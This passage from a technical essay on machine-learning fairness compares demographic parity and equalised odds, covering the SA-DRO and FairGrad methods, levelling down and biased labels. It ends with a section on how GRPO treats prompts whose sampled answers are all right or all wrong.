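The penalty nearly closed both gaps, almost entirely by changing predictions for the minority. The share of white defendants predicted to reoffend doubled, and the share of women predicted to have high incomes almost tripled. The majority's figures changed by a percentage point or less. Logistic regression with a different parity penalty gave similar results.

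Overall accuracy fell by only 1.2 points on Compas and 1.9 on Adult. But if the majority's accuracy stayed the same, accuracy for the minority, who make up a fifth of the people, dropped by about 6 points on Compas and 9.5 on Adult. This is an inference from the averages, since the main results include only overall accuracy.

A third test used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The model predicted gender, and the groups were people with blond hair (80%) and without it (20%). A network trained to minimise average loss classified 57.3% of the people without blond hair as female. Adding a parity penalty raised this to 98.8%. If the first figure is close to the true share, the model with the penalty was wrong about at least four in ten of them. Lei and colleagues describe overall accuracy as almost unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with these figures, because so many errors in a fifth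 of the photographs would lower overall accuracy by about eight points.

The most informative test used federated learning, in which several organisations ("clients") train one shared model without pooling their data. Lei and colleagues split Adult between four clients. Women made up 80% of the first client's training data and 20% of each other client's. They did the same with hair colour on CelebA, using five clients. For comparison, each client also trained a model on its own data alone. The table shows accuracy, and any penalty used is the KDE penalty.

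| Training | Adult: client 1 | Adult: others | CelebA: client 1 | CelebA: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model, average loss | 82.5% | 90.3% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Own model, average loss | 81.6% | 89.0% | 91.8% | 90.3% |
| Shared model, parity penalty | 74.8% | 89.9% | 65.6% | 88.8% |
| Own model, parity penalty | 79.0% | 88.2% | 69.7% | 87.6% |

On Adult, the parity penalty lowered the shared model's accuracy for client 1 from 82.5% to 74.8%, while the other clients lost less than half a point. Part of that drop would have happened without the other clients, since the penalty also lowered client 1's accuracy by 2.6 points when it trained alone. The rest is the effect of the majority. Without the penalty, client 1's accuracy was 0.9 points higher with the shared model than when it trained alone, but with the penalty it was 4.2 points lower. The theorem explains this change. Women are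 the majority in client 1's own data, so a model trained only on that data can select at a rate close to theirs, whereas the shared model selects at a rate close to men's.

On CelebA, parity itself caused most of the drop. Client 1 lost 22 points when it imposed the penalty on its own model, and another 4 from being in the minority of a shared model. The average-loss model's selection rates differed by about 40 points between people with and without blond hair, so equalising those rates required many wrong predictions whichever group was larger.

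These tests measure each client rather than each group, so client 1's accuracy covers both its men and its women. On Adult, each client also had only 750 test samples.

A method can narrow the gap in selection rates without concentrating errors in one group. *FairSplit* (2026) introduces a technique that separates parts of a model's internal representation, and tests it on a version of CelebA in which one group makes up 5% of the training data. Compared with average-loss training, the technique cut the gap in selection rates from 54 points to 18. It also cut the gap in equalised odds from 79 points to 7, which could not have happened if the errors had merely moved to one group. Average precision, which measures how well the model ranks positives above negatives, fell from 84.1% to 80.7%. *FairSplit* reports average precision only for all groups combined, so we can't tell how much the minority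 gained or lost.

### SA-DRO, a proposed remedy

Lei and colleagues propose to keep demographic parity but stop the majority from dictating the common selection rate. Their method, sensitive attribute-based distributionally robust optimization (SA-DRO), trains the model against the least favourable mix of groups within some distance of the real mix. It works as follows:

1. Give each group a weight equal to its real share of the training data.
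2. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss plus the parity penalty.
3. Raise the weight of groups on which the model does badly, relative to the others.
4. If the weights are now too far from the real shares, move them back to the nearest permitted values.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In the experiments, a penalty replaced the fixed limit in step 4. The penalty grows with the distance from the real shares, and adjusting it lets developers choose any point between the original mix of groups and an equal one.

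In the example of 1,000 people, SA-DRO with exact parity changes nothing as long as the permitted weights keep B below half of the total. Once B's weight can exceed half, the best common selection rate falls from 60% to 40%, midway between the two base rates. B then has 40 errors instead of 80, but A has 160 instead of none. Under parity, the two error rates must still add up to at least 40 points, so SA-DRO can only make them more equal.

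The trained models behaved in much the same way. On Compas, the average-loss model selected 54% of one group and 25% of the other, while SA-DRO selected about 38% of each, close to the midpoint. On Adult, the average-loss model selected 26% and 8%, while SA-DRO selected about 16% of each group, again close to the midpoint. Overall accuracy fell by a further 0.8 points on Compas and 0.7 on Adult.

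It is less clear whether SA-DRO makes sharing a model worthwhile for the minority client. On Adult, it raised client 1's accuracy under the KDE penalty from 74.8% to 79.3% and lowered the other clients' accuracy by 0.3 points. Client 1's own model scored 79.0%, which Lei and colleagues count as a win for SA-DRO, but the difference is only about two of the 750 test samples, and the SA-DRO model had a slightly larger gap in selection rates. With another parity penalty, client 1's own model was marginally better, at 79.1% against 79.0%. On CelebA, SA-DRO raised client 1's accuracy from 65.6% to 69.0%, still below the 69.7% of its own parity-constrained model and far below the 94.8% of the shared model without a penalty.

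So on Adult, SA-DRO undoes most of the harm from being outnumbered but little of the harm from enforcing parity when base rates differ.

### When the labels are wrong

All of these accuracy figures depend on the recorded labels being correct, and the main defence of demographic parity is that they often aren't. Fairlearn's guide gives two situations in which demographic parity makes sense. In one, the data misrepresent the world, as when a prejudiced organisation has rejected qualified women and a model learns from its decisions. In the other, the data are accurate but record something unjust, such as higher crime rates that result from heavier policing. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) likewise recommends demographic parity when labels are untrustworthy, though it warns that demographic parity is particularly easy to game.

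The 1,000-person example can illustrate the first situation. The records show base rates of 60% in A and 20% in B. Suppose the true rate in B is also 60%, but a prejudiced official recorded a random two-thirds of B's positives as negative. Of the 120 people in B who are truly positive, only 40 have a positive label. Most people with their features are labelled negative, so a model trained without a constraint rejects all of B and is wrong about those 120.

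Under demographic parity, the same model must select 120 people from B. It picks the 120 who are truly positive, because some people with their features are recorded as positive and nobody else in B is. Every prediction is correct, but measured against the records, 80 of the selections count as false positives and accuracy on B is 60%, the same as in the original example, where the errors were real. Recorded accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish a case where the groups really differ, and the pull towards the majority's base rate is harmful, from one where only the records differ and the pull is helpful.

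Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study when fairness constraints can correct biased data in this way. They assume that the best classifier selects the same share of each group, and that the disadvantaged group's positive examples are sometimes mislabelled or missing. In one illustration, half of B belongs on the positive side of the ideal boundary. A third of the labels are noise, so that side has two positives for every negative. If only one in three of B's positives reaches the training data, negatives outnumber positives there by three to two, and average-loss training rejects everyone in B.

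Blum and Stangl prove that training with an equal opportunity constraint recovers the best classifier in a wide range of such cases, provided that the labels aren't too noisy and group A is large enough. Demographic parity recovers it in fewer cases. If people are only mislabelled, everyone stays in the data and the best classifier still selects equal shares of the two groups. But those shares can differ when positive examples are missing from the data. In the illustration, the best classifier would select half of A but only 42% of the people left in B, so enforcing parity on the training data rules it out. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) derives conditions for recovery under more general data distributions.

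Random mislabelling is also a favourable case for demographic parity. Suppose instead that the official rejected everyone in B from certain postcodes. The model cannot tell the 80 truly positive people from those postcodes apart from the 80 true negatives in B. Parity requires it to select 80 of these 160 people, and it can do no better than chance, so on average 40 of its selections are right and 40 are wrong. Its true accuracy on B is 60%, the same as without the constraint. As with the company that drew names at random, parity has corrected how many people are selected but not which people.

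Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether labels are biased. When Ceccon and colleagues relabelled every high-earning woman in the Adult dataset as a low earner, the logistic regression's balanced accuracy fell only from 0.77 to 0.73, but the gap between its true positive rates for men and women grew large. Comparisons between groups can also mislead. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) finds that if enough reoffending by white defendants in Compas went unrecorded, some measured differences between Black and white defendants could be the reverse of the real ones.

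The assumption that a fair world would show equal rates is at least partly testable. *How to be fair?* (2024) notes that if the assumption holds, an accurate model of the fair world automatically satisfies demographic parity, so accuracy and parity don't conflict. The paper also proves that data produced by mislabelling such a world must meet a certain condition, and judges it improbable that one of its datasets arose this way. *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions* (2020) builds the assumption into a model that treats each recorded label as a distorted copy of a hidden fair one. The model recovered the hidden labels well in synthetic data, where the researchers knew them, but in real data they are unknown.

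The second justification, that accurate labels can record an injustice, doesn't depend on hidden labels. A supporter of parity accepts some errors to give a disadvantaged group more opportunities, but some ways of doing this are better than others. Dwork and colleagues suggest matching members of the disadvantaged group as closely as possible to members of the other group, treating similar people within each group similarly, and giving each person the same treatment as their match. This achieves demographic parity while preventing an employer from deliberately choosing the weakest candidates.

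Another safeguard is to add criteria. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) adjust a trained classifier's decisions to approximately satisfy demographic parity, equalised odds and equal precision together. On Compas and a dataset of incomes, their method changed few decisions and lost little more accuracy than necessary. Careless hiring from one group would fail equalised odds and equal precision, but only if the recorded labels are sound.

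## What equalised odds guarantees a minority and what it does not

Equalised odds rules out the careless hiring that demographic parity allows. The company that judged group A's applicants well and drew group B's names at random had a true positive rate of 90% in A and 50% in B, and a false positive rate of 10% in A and 50% in B. Hiring enough people from B to satisfy demographic parity does not close those gaps. To satisfy equalised odds, the company has to judge B's applicants more accurately or A's less accurately.

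Under equalised odds, qualified people have the same chance of getting the job in both groups, and unqualified people in one group have the same chance as unqualified people in the other. The model therefore can't have higher error rates for the minority, which makes the case against equalised odds narrower than the case against demographic parity. Critics can still object that the error rates may be equally bad for everyone, or that equal rates leave out something else that matters.

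Accuracy is one thing they leave out. When a classifier satisfies equalised odds, the identity for accuracy gives

accuracy(A) − accuracy(B) = (base rate(A) − base rate(B)) × (TPR − (1 − FPR))

Equalised odds does not guarantee equal accuracy across groups. Suppose the true positive rate is 90% and the false positive rate 40% in both groups A and B, but half of A and only a tenth of B are actually positive. Accuracy is then 75% in A and 63% in B, because the model classifies positives correctly more often than negatives, and B has a larger share of negatives. If it classified both equally well, accuracy would be the same in the two groups.

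### Reaching equal rates by adding errors

A coin flip satisfies equalised odds, because it selects half of the truly positive people and half of the truly negative people in every group. Hardt and colleagues' method for adjusting a trained classifier's predictions can add similar randomness to good predictions. For each group, the method sets the probability that a positive prediction stays positive and the probability that a negative one becomes positive. It finds these probabilities by solving a small optimisation problem that minimises expected loss while giving both groups the same true positive and false positive rates.

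A developer can satisfy equalised odds by making predictions worse for the majority, without improving them for the minority. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people are in group A and the rest are in group B. A classifier has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% in A, compared with 70% and 30% in B. Randomly changing predictions adds no information about anyone, so it can't make B's predictions as accurate as A's, but it can make A's as inaccurate as B's. If the developer flips a random quarter of A's predictions, A's true positive rate becomes 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%, and its false positive rate becomes 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 30%. Both rates now match B's, and A's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 70% while B's is unchanged.

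Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates. Because A is so much larger than B, the most accurate way to meet this requirement leaves A's predictions unchanged and turns two-thirds of B's negative predictions into positive ones.

| Adjustment | A: TPR, FPR | B: TPR, FPR | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90%, 10% | 70%, 30% | 90% | 70% | 88% |
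| Equal opportunity | 90%, 10% | 90%, 77% | 90% | 57% | 87% |
| Equalised odds | 70%, 30% | 70%, 30% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The result is worse when positives are rare. If only a fifth of each group were positive, a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% would give 70% accuracy, while predicting negative for everybody would give 80%. The most accurate adjustment that satisfies equalised odds would then miss every positive in A, although the original classifier found nine in ten of them. Developers can avoid this outcome by counting a missed positive as worse than a false alarm, and in this example twice as bad is enough.

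If the classifier produces a score, the developer can also choose a different cut-off for each group. A group's ROC curve shows its true and false positive rates at every possible cut-off. The performance lost to equalised odds depends on how the groups' curves compare. If the curves coincide and the groups are only at different points on them, separate cut-offs can equalise both rates without randomising decisions. But if B's curve lies below A's throughout, equalised odds requires lowering A's performance to the level of B's curve.

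Hardt and colleagues measured the cost of fairness criteria to a hypothetical lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 with race as the sensitive attribute. They assumed that the lender profits from borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. The scores predicted default more accurately for white people than for the minority groups. The lender kept 92.8% of its maximum profit under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalised odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. Equalised odds also made it slightly harder for creditworthy people in every group to get a loan.

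### Equal error rates, unequal precision

Equalised odds fixes how the model treats people given their true labels. It does not fix how often a positive prediction is right, because that also depends on the base rate p:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Suppose the true positive rate is 80% and the false positive rate 20% in both groups, but the base rate is 50% in A and 5% in B. Among 1,000 people from A, the model selects 400 of the 500 actual positives and 100 of the 500 actual negatives, so 80% of its positive predictions are right. Among 1,000 people from B, it selects 40 of the 50 actual positives and 190 of the 950 actual negatives, so only about 17% of its positive predictions are right.

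Bargh and colleagues trace the best-known dispute over fairness criteria to this conflict between equal precision and equalised odds. The designers of Compas, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, aimed for equal precision across groups. A later study found that it failed equalised odds because it wrongly flagged African-American defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. In Bargh and colleagues' invented mortgage example, the two groups have equal error rates, but 33% of positive predictions are correct for the experienced workforce and 10% for the young workforce. *Survival After Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer*, which develops a model to predict patients' survival, also cautions that equalising error rates can lower one group's precision.

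Precision is low in B because positives are scarce there, not necessarily because the model has learned B badly. In the 80% and 20% example, a member of B with a positive prediction is about three and a half times as likely to be truly positive as an average member of B, compared with 1.6 times in A. While the base rates differ, no classifier that makes mistakes can satisfy both equalised odds and equal precision. Low precision can still harm the group heavily. If a positive prediction leads to a police search, 190 of the 230 people searched in B are innocent.

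### The levelling-down critique

Making group A worse off without helping group B, as the flipped predictions did, is called levelling down. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that parity criteria encourage it. They also use the term when every group is made worse off.

They explain that equal opportunity does not specify how high the true positive rate must be, so developers normally choose the most accurate model that satisfies the criterion. Changing the predictions the model is least confident about loses the least accuracy, and both groups have some of these. Closing a gap with the least loss of accuracy therefore means turning some of B's uncertain negatives positive and some of A's uncertain positives negative. Raising B to A's level would mean changing well-supported predictions.

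They illustrate this with an imagined system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases in Black patients than in white patients. The hospital first reclassifies uncertain Black patients as high-risk. This catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans, and the hospital continues until the extra false alarms become unacceptable. If a gap remains, the hospital can close it only by reclassifying some white patients as low-risk. It then misses more cancers in white patients, and no Black patient is better off.

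Only the second step is levelling down in the strict sense, and a model that satisfies the criterion usually reflects both steps. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran tutorial code from two open-source toolkits. On the Adult income data, a constraint on true positive rates raised the rate for women and lowered it for men, while a constraint on true negative rates did the reverse. On the German credit data, a method that reweights training samples also helped women and hurt men. They concede that these results don't establish whether the losses were avoidable. They blame the usual way of reporting fairness, which gives only the gap between groups and so hides who gained and who lost.

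Some would replace equal rates across groups with minimum rates, such as a true positive rate of at least some level in every group. *OxEnsemble* (2025), a paper on medical images, also argues that minimum rates often suit medicine better. A minimum true positive rate needs a check on the false positive rate, though, because a model can meet any such minimum by predicting positive for everybody.

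### Measured cases

The clearest evidence of levelling down comes from image classifiers. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested a range of published fairness methods on the CelebA photographs, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The methods included oversampling, parity penalties and adversarial training, in which a second network tries to guess the attribute. They compared each method with an unconstrained version of the same network and averaged the results over 13 labels. Every existing method lowered accuracy for both sexes, including the one for which the network was already less accurate. All but one also lowered true positive rates, which equal opportunity compares between groups.

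Zietlow and colleagues attribute this to the flexibility of large networks, which can classify their training images almost perfectly. A perfect classifier satisfies equalised odds, so a constraint on the training data has almost nothing to correct, and the gap appears only on new images. A method can still narrow the gap by making the network worse overall, because purely random predictions have no gap. The explanation doesn't apply to demographic parity, which a perfect classifier can violate, or to small models that make many errors on their training data.

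One method adds synthetic photographs, blended from similar real ones, for whichever group has the lowest accuracy. With 10,000 training images and the two sexes as groups, it raised accuracy for the sex with lower accuracy from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the gap in true positive rates widened from 23 percentage points to 25. Someone judging by equal opportunity, which compares true positive rates, would have rejected the new model even though it was slightly more accurate for both that sex and people overall.

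The two aims need not conflict, however. In another test, Zietlow and colleagues used 160,000 images and grouped people by both sex and true label. Accuracy within each group is then a true positive rate or a true negative rate, so the method was improving the lowest of the rates that equalised odds compares. That rate rose from 62% to 68%, and the gap in true positive rates narrowed from 22 points to 12. Overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

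Zhang (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, compared nine methods on two large collections of X-rays and found that the methods that closed gaps between groups did so by worsening performance for every group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites earlier theoretical work by Hu and Chen, which also found that enforcing equality can leave every group worse off.

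Meta's ad delivery provides an example from a deployed system, though it concerns parity in who sees ads, not equalised odds. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers ads for opportunities. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the change with real ads. The change reduced the disparities that the settlement measured but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads. The settlement's metrics did not require the total number of views to stay the same.

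Other clinical studies have narrowed the gaps with little apparent loss of performance. *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning* describes a COVID-19 prediction model trained to hide patients' ethnicity. The researchers used the standard deviation to measure how much true and false positive rates varied between ethnic groups. The spread in true positive rates fell from 3.9 points to 2.2 at one hospital group, but by only 0.1 points at three others, too little to matter. The spread in false positive rates fell at three of the four and stayed the same at the other. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well a model ranks positives above negatives, fell by at most 0.01 at any of them.

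Palmer and Jenkinson (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, reported smaller gaps in equalised odds on two sets of medical images, with minimal effect on AUC. At each training step, their penalty targets the groups whose scores deviate most. They point out that at a shared cut-off, a model can overdiagnose one group, with high true and false positive rates, and underdiagnose another, with low ones. Such groups may have similar ROC curves and need only a shift along them, which would explain why the gaps narrowed with so little effect on AUC.

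So levelling down is common in image classifiers but not inevitable. Neither of these newer results shows whether predictions improved for the worst-served group, because overall AUC can stay the same while one group's predictions get worse.

### Two defences

Some egalitarians accept levelling down. Strict egalitarians hold that equality is good in itself, so serving everyone equally badly is better in at least one respect than serving them unequally. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention the example of abolishing public housing. This would remove an inequality in who has it, which a strict egalitarian has to count as a gain even though tenants would lose their homes. Most egalitarians are pluralists who also value people's welfare, so they can reject levelling down.

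A pluralist might still support some levelling down if greater equality brought other benefits, such as less stigma or resentment. Mittelstadt and colleagues allow for this, but object that researchers rarely measure such benefits and so can't show that they outweigh the harm. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* takes the milder egalitarian position that differences in a model's performance deserve ethical scrutiny whichever group they favour, but that not all of them carry equal weight. This position supports measuring every gap, but doesn't require closing every gap regardless of the harm.

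The egalitarian reply is more persuasive when groups compete for something scarce. If a bank can make only a fixed number of loans, each loan it withholds from A can go to someone in B. Cancer diagnosis is different because missing a tumour in one patient does not help the hospital find one in another.

Hardt and colleagues instead defend equalised odds as an incentive to improve predictions for small groups. An unconstrained company loses little by predicting a small group badly, so it has little reason to improve. Under equalised odds, those bad predictions limit the company's accuracy for all its customers. In the earlier example, suppose the company could collect better data and improve B's rates from 70% and 30% to 80% and 20%. Without a constraint, its overall accuracy would rise from 88% to 89%. Under equalised odds, it would rise from 70% to 80%, a gain ten times as large, because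 A's rates could improve along with B's.

This argument holds only if better data is available at an affordable price. If no available feature captures what makes B hard to predict, nobody can remove the loss. The company also doesn't bear all of it, because in the meantime creditworthy people in A are denied loans when their predictions are randomly flipped. In their credit study, Hardt and colleagues calculated how much profit a lender would forgo, but did not test whether lenders respond by improving their data. They recommend adjusting predictions in this way only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

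### When a constraint recovers the best classifier

The critique so far assumes that the training data represent the people on whom the model will be used. If they don't, a fairness constraint can make the model more accurate. Blum and Stangl give an exact condition for a case in which some of a disadvantaged group's positive examples never reach the training data. Let

- r be group B's share of the people;
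- η be the share of labels that differ from the best classifier's prediction, because of noise;
- β be the share of B's positive examples that reach the training data.

Average-loss training with an equal opportunity constraint then recovers the best classifier if

(1 − r) × (1 − 2η) + r × ((1 − η) × β − η) > 0

Among the people the best classifier would select, positive labels in A outnumber negative ones by 1 − 2η per person. In B, the missing examples reduce this surplus to (1 − η) × β − η. If B's surplus is negative, unconstrained training rejects everyone in B. With the constraint, rejecting all of B would mean rejecting all of A too, which adds errors as long as the combined surplus is positive.

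In the illustration from Blum and Stangl described earlier, η and β are both one-third. The surplus is 1/3 in A and −1/9 in B, so the constraint works whenever B makes up less than three-quarters of the people. If B makes up a quarter and η is below 3/7, the constraint works as long as some of B's positives remain in the data.

The proof assumes that the best classifier selects the same share of each group and has the same error rate in both, so base rates are equal. The model can use a different rule for each group. The proof also assumes unlimited data, which is a serious limitation here because a small group often has too few samples of any kind.

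Equalised odds works under the same condition when positives are missing at random, because their absence changes neither of B's rates. It fails when the positives are present but mislabelled. Suppose 50 of 100 people in B are truly positive and the records list 10 of them as negative. A perfect classifier selects those 10, so its false positive rate measured against the records is 10/60, or 17%, in B and zero in A. Equalised odds therefore rules out the perfect classifier, while equal opportunity allows it because the 40 recorded positives are a random sample of the true ones and the classifier finds all of them.

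*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* shows that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in their setting, and extends the result for equal opportunity in three ways:

- The noise can vary from person to person, up to a fixed limit.
- The data can follow any distribution if the ideal classifier may abstain on uncertain people. The constraint then recovers its predictions for everyone else, provided that they satisfy equal opportunity.
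- The model can be of any type if its best version satisfies equal opportunity and remains best after small changes to the data.

The third extension covers only much milder bias than the original theorem does. B can be scarce overall, but its positive and negative examples must reach the training data at nearly the same rate. According to the paper, recovery can also become impossible if the same bias distorts the data repeatedly.

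Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, consider a different problem, in which the training data contain groups in the wrong proportions but represent each group faithfully. They begin with a constraint that simply makes the two groups' losses equal. It lowers the average loss in the population where the model will be used if the majority's share there is below

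(L(B) − common loss) / (L(B) − L(A))

where L(A) and L(B) are the losses without the constraint. Suppose these are 0.10 and 0.30. If the constraint levels A down to 0.30, the threshold is zero, and no mix of groups makes it worthwhile. If retraining instead finds a model with a loss of 0.15 in both groups, the threshold is 0.75, and the constraint helps wherever the majority is less than three-quarters of the people. It has to improve B's predictions to help at all.

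Maity and colleagues prove that enforcing equalised odds in training recovers the best classifier for the target population if three conditions hold: that classifier satisfies equalised odds, the model's losses for each combination of group and label are the same in the training and target populations, and the overall share of positives is also the same. The proportions of the groups can differ by any amount. The first condition isn't enough by itself. The researchers construct a case in which the best classifier is fair, but enforcing fairness on skewed training data still makes predictions worse.

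They tested the theory on Compas, dividing defendants into four groups by sex and by whether they were white. Over 100 random splits of the data, they compared logistic regression under tight and loose equalised-odds constraints. On test data with the same mix of groups as the training data, the tight constraint lowered accuracy from 66.8% to 66.0%. On test data with equal numbers from each group, it raised accuracy from 63.4% to 65.2%. Predictions must therefore have improved for at least one group, so the constraint did more than make predictions worse for the groups that had been better served.

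## How training rules can give less weight to samples the model gets wrong

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, one of the smooth losses under which errors raise a sample's influence instead of lowering it. The model gives each person a score z, and the sigmoid function turns z into a probability p that the person is positive. The loss is −ln(p) for a truly positive person and −ln(1 − p) for a truly negative one. Training moves each score against its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with the score:

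gradient for one person = p − y

Here y is 1 for a truly positive person and 0 for a truly negative one. If the model gives a truly positive person a 1% probability of being positive, the size of the gradient is 0.99. At 50% the size is 0.5, and at 99% it is 0.01.

Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 90% for each of 900 people in group A, and 40% for each of 100 people in group B. A's total pull on the model is 900 × 0.1 = 90, and B's is 100 × 0.6 = 60. Because the model does worse on B, B supplies 40% of the pull with only 10% of the people. A's pull still outweighs B's if the two groups pull in opposite directions. So the critics' claim can hold only where developers add something to this loss or replace it.

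### The pull of a parity penalty

A selection rate changes in jumps as people cross the cut-off, so it has no useful gradient. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, use a common substitute, the average predicted probability in each group. Write D for A's average minus B's, and let the penalty be λD², where λ sets its strength. The derivative of D² is 2D times the derivative of D, each person contributes p/n to the average of a group of n people, and the derivative of the sigmoid is p(1 − p). This gives:

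gradient for a member of A = 2λD × p(1 − p) / number of people in A

gradient for a member of B = −2λD × p(1 − p) / number of people in B

The penalty does not depend on the label y. If A has the higher average score, the penalty lowers every score in A and raises every score in B, whether or not the person is truly positive.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and 0.0099 at 1%. The penalty's pull on a truly positive member of B with a probability of 1% is therefore about 1/25 of its pull on one at 50%. The penalty mostly changes predictions for people the model is unsure about, much as the hospital in Mittelstadt and colleagues' example first reclassifies patients whose classification is uncertain.

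The penalty does not cancel the pull that a serious error already has under cross-entropy. Take the 900 and 100 people again, with λ = 1, D = 0.2 and cross-entropy averaged over all 1,000:

| Member of B | Pull from cross-entropy | Pull from the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive, p = 1% | up, 0.00099 | up, 0.00004 |
| Truly negative, p = 50% | down, 0.00050 | up, 0.00100 |

The penalty adds only 4% to the correction of the serious error. For the truly negative person, it is twice as strong as cross-entropy and pushes the predicted probability up when it should go down. With these numbers, the penalty outweighs cross-entropy for every truly negative member of B whose predicted probability is below 75%.

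The penalty still gives small groups influence, because its formula divides by group size. A member of B gets nine times the pull of a member of A with the same probability. The same effect moves the smaller group's cut-off further in the most accurate classifier under demographic parity. But the penalty's pull isn't directed at correcting B's errors, and all of it ends when D reaches zero, however many errors remain.

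The 1/25 figure depends on how the developer writes the penalty. A penalty on the gap in average scores, instead of average probabilities, would pull equally on every score in a group, still regardless of the labels.

An equalised odds penalty uses labels. It adds the squared gap between groups A and B in average predicted probability among truly positive people to the same squared gap among truly negative people. If B's truly positive people have the lower average, the penalty corrects errors by raising their scores, but it also creates errors by lowering the scores of A's truly positive people. If the model selects too readily from B, so that both averages are higher there, the penalty lowers the scores of B's truly positive people as well as those of its truly negative people. The penalty's gradient also contains the factor p(1 − p), and the gradient vanishes when both gaps close, which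 happens when a flexible model fits all its training data.

### Group weights that follow the gap

Developers can also change how much each group's loss counts. Maheshwari and Perrot (2022), in *FairGrad*, start with weights equal to the groups' shares of the data and update them after every training step. For accuracy parity, their rule amounts to:

λ(g) increases by 0.01 × (overall error rate − error rate(g))

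weight(g) = share(g) × (1 + sum of all λ) − λ(g)

FairGrad gives more weight to the group that the model gets wrong more often. Suppose group A makes up 90% of the people and has an error rate of 10%, while group B makes up the other 10% and has an error rate of 40%. The overall error rate is 13%. If these rates stayed fixed for 100 steps, FairGrad would raise B's weight from 0.10 to about 0.35 and lower A's from 0.90 to about 0.65.

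However, its weights respond to the gap between the groups, not the level of error, so they would stop changing if both groups had error rates of 40%. If the gap in the example persisted, A's weight would fall below zero after about 366 steps, and training would then reward errors in A.

Maheshwari and Perrot prove that accuracy parity sometimes requires negative weights. This happens if some unequal model has a lower error rate in its worst-served group than the most accurate equal model has overall. Every group would then be better off under the unequal model, so reaching equality means levelling down. Maheshwari and Perrot make this connection themselves and offer a version that tolerates a small gap.

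For demographic parity, FairGrad has to treat positives and negatives differently, because false positives also raise the selection rate. If the model selects too few people from B, FairGrad gives more weight to people in B whose true label is positive and less to those whose true label is negative. Errors on people in B with negative labels then count less in training, so the critics' claim holds here for part of the group.

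In one test, Maheshwari and Perrot fine-tuned an image classifier on photographs of faces, with race as the sensitive attribute. For predicting gender, FairGrad cut the average departure from demographic parity from 0.045 to 0.011, and accuracy fell from 86.9% to 84.0%. For predicting age, it cut the average departure from equalised odds from 0.084 to 0.051, and accuracy fell from 68.7% to 64.9%. These averages do not show whether predictions improved for the worst-served group.

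### Why GRPO learns nothing from uniform failure

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and k of G answers to a prompt are correct. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the scores that GRPO gives the answers by comparing them, which researchers call advantages:

advantage of each correct answer = √((G − k) / k)

advantage of each wrong answer = −√(k / (G − k))

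If one of ten answers is correct, that answer gets an advantage of 3 and each wrong answer gets −1/3. If all ten are wrong, every advantage is zero.

A rare correct answer therefore has a large advantage, but it is the only correct answer to learn from. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that when k of a prompt's G answers are correct, the prompt's whole update equals √(k(G − k))/G times the contrast between its correct and wrong answers. With ten answers, that multiplier is 0.3 if one is correct, 0.5 if five are, and zero if none or all are. The proof covers right-or-wrong rewards at the start of each round of updates and leaves out GRPO's other terms.

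Bay and Yearick use the word "silent" for a prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability s, then

chance that the prompt is silent = s^G + (1 − s)^G

The next table gives this chance for ten answers. It also gives the average multiplier, relative to a prompt with a 50% success rate, for GRPO and for a variant that subtracts the average reward but does not divide by the spread.

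| Success rate | Chance of silence | Average multiplier, GRPO | Average multiplier, no division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| 5% | 60% | 27% | 19% |
| 20% | 11% | 75% | 64% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 11% | 75% | 64% |
| 95% | 60% | 27% | 19% |

Silent prompts are common in practice. Bay and Yearick used a set of 215,608 maths problems, each attempted 64 times by a language model. With eight answers per prompt, 44% of the problems would be silent. The model solved 7.2% of them on every attempt and 4.0% on none, so those would almost certainly be silent however many answers it gave. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, found that 51.4% of another set of 37,970 maths problems were silent when an untrained model gave eight answers to each.

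A prompt whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong can still affect training, because many versions of GRPO also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model on 190 problems, each of which had earlier received 512 answers that were all correct or all wrong. The advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the updates, so training mainly kept the model near its starting point.

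*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) offers evidence that uniform failure is worse than uniform success. Across checkpoints of two GRPO variants, it reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems whose answers all failed and the model's relative performance. Part of this correlation follows almost by definition, because a weaker model gets every answer wrong on more problems.

### Whether GRPO favours majority cases

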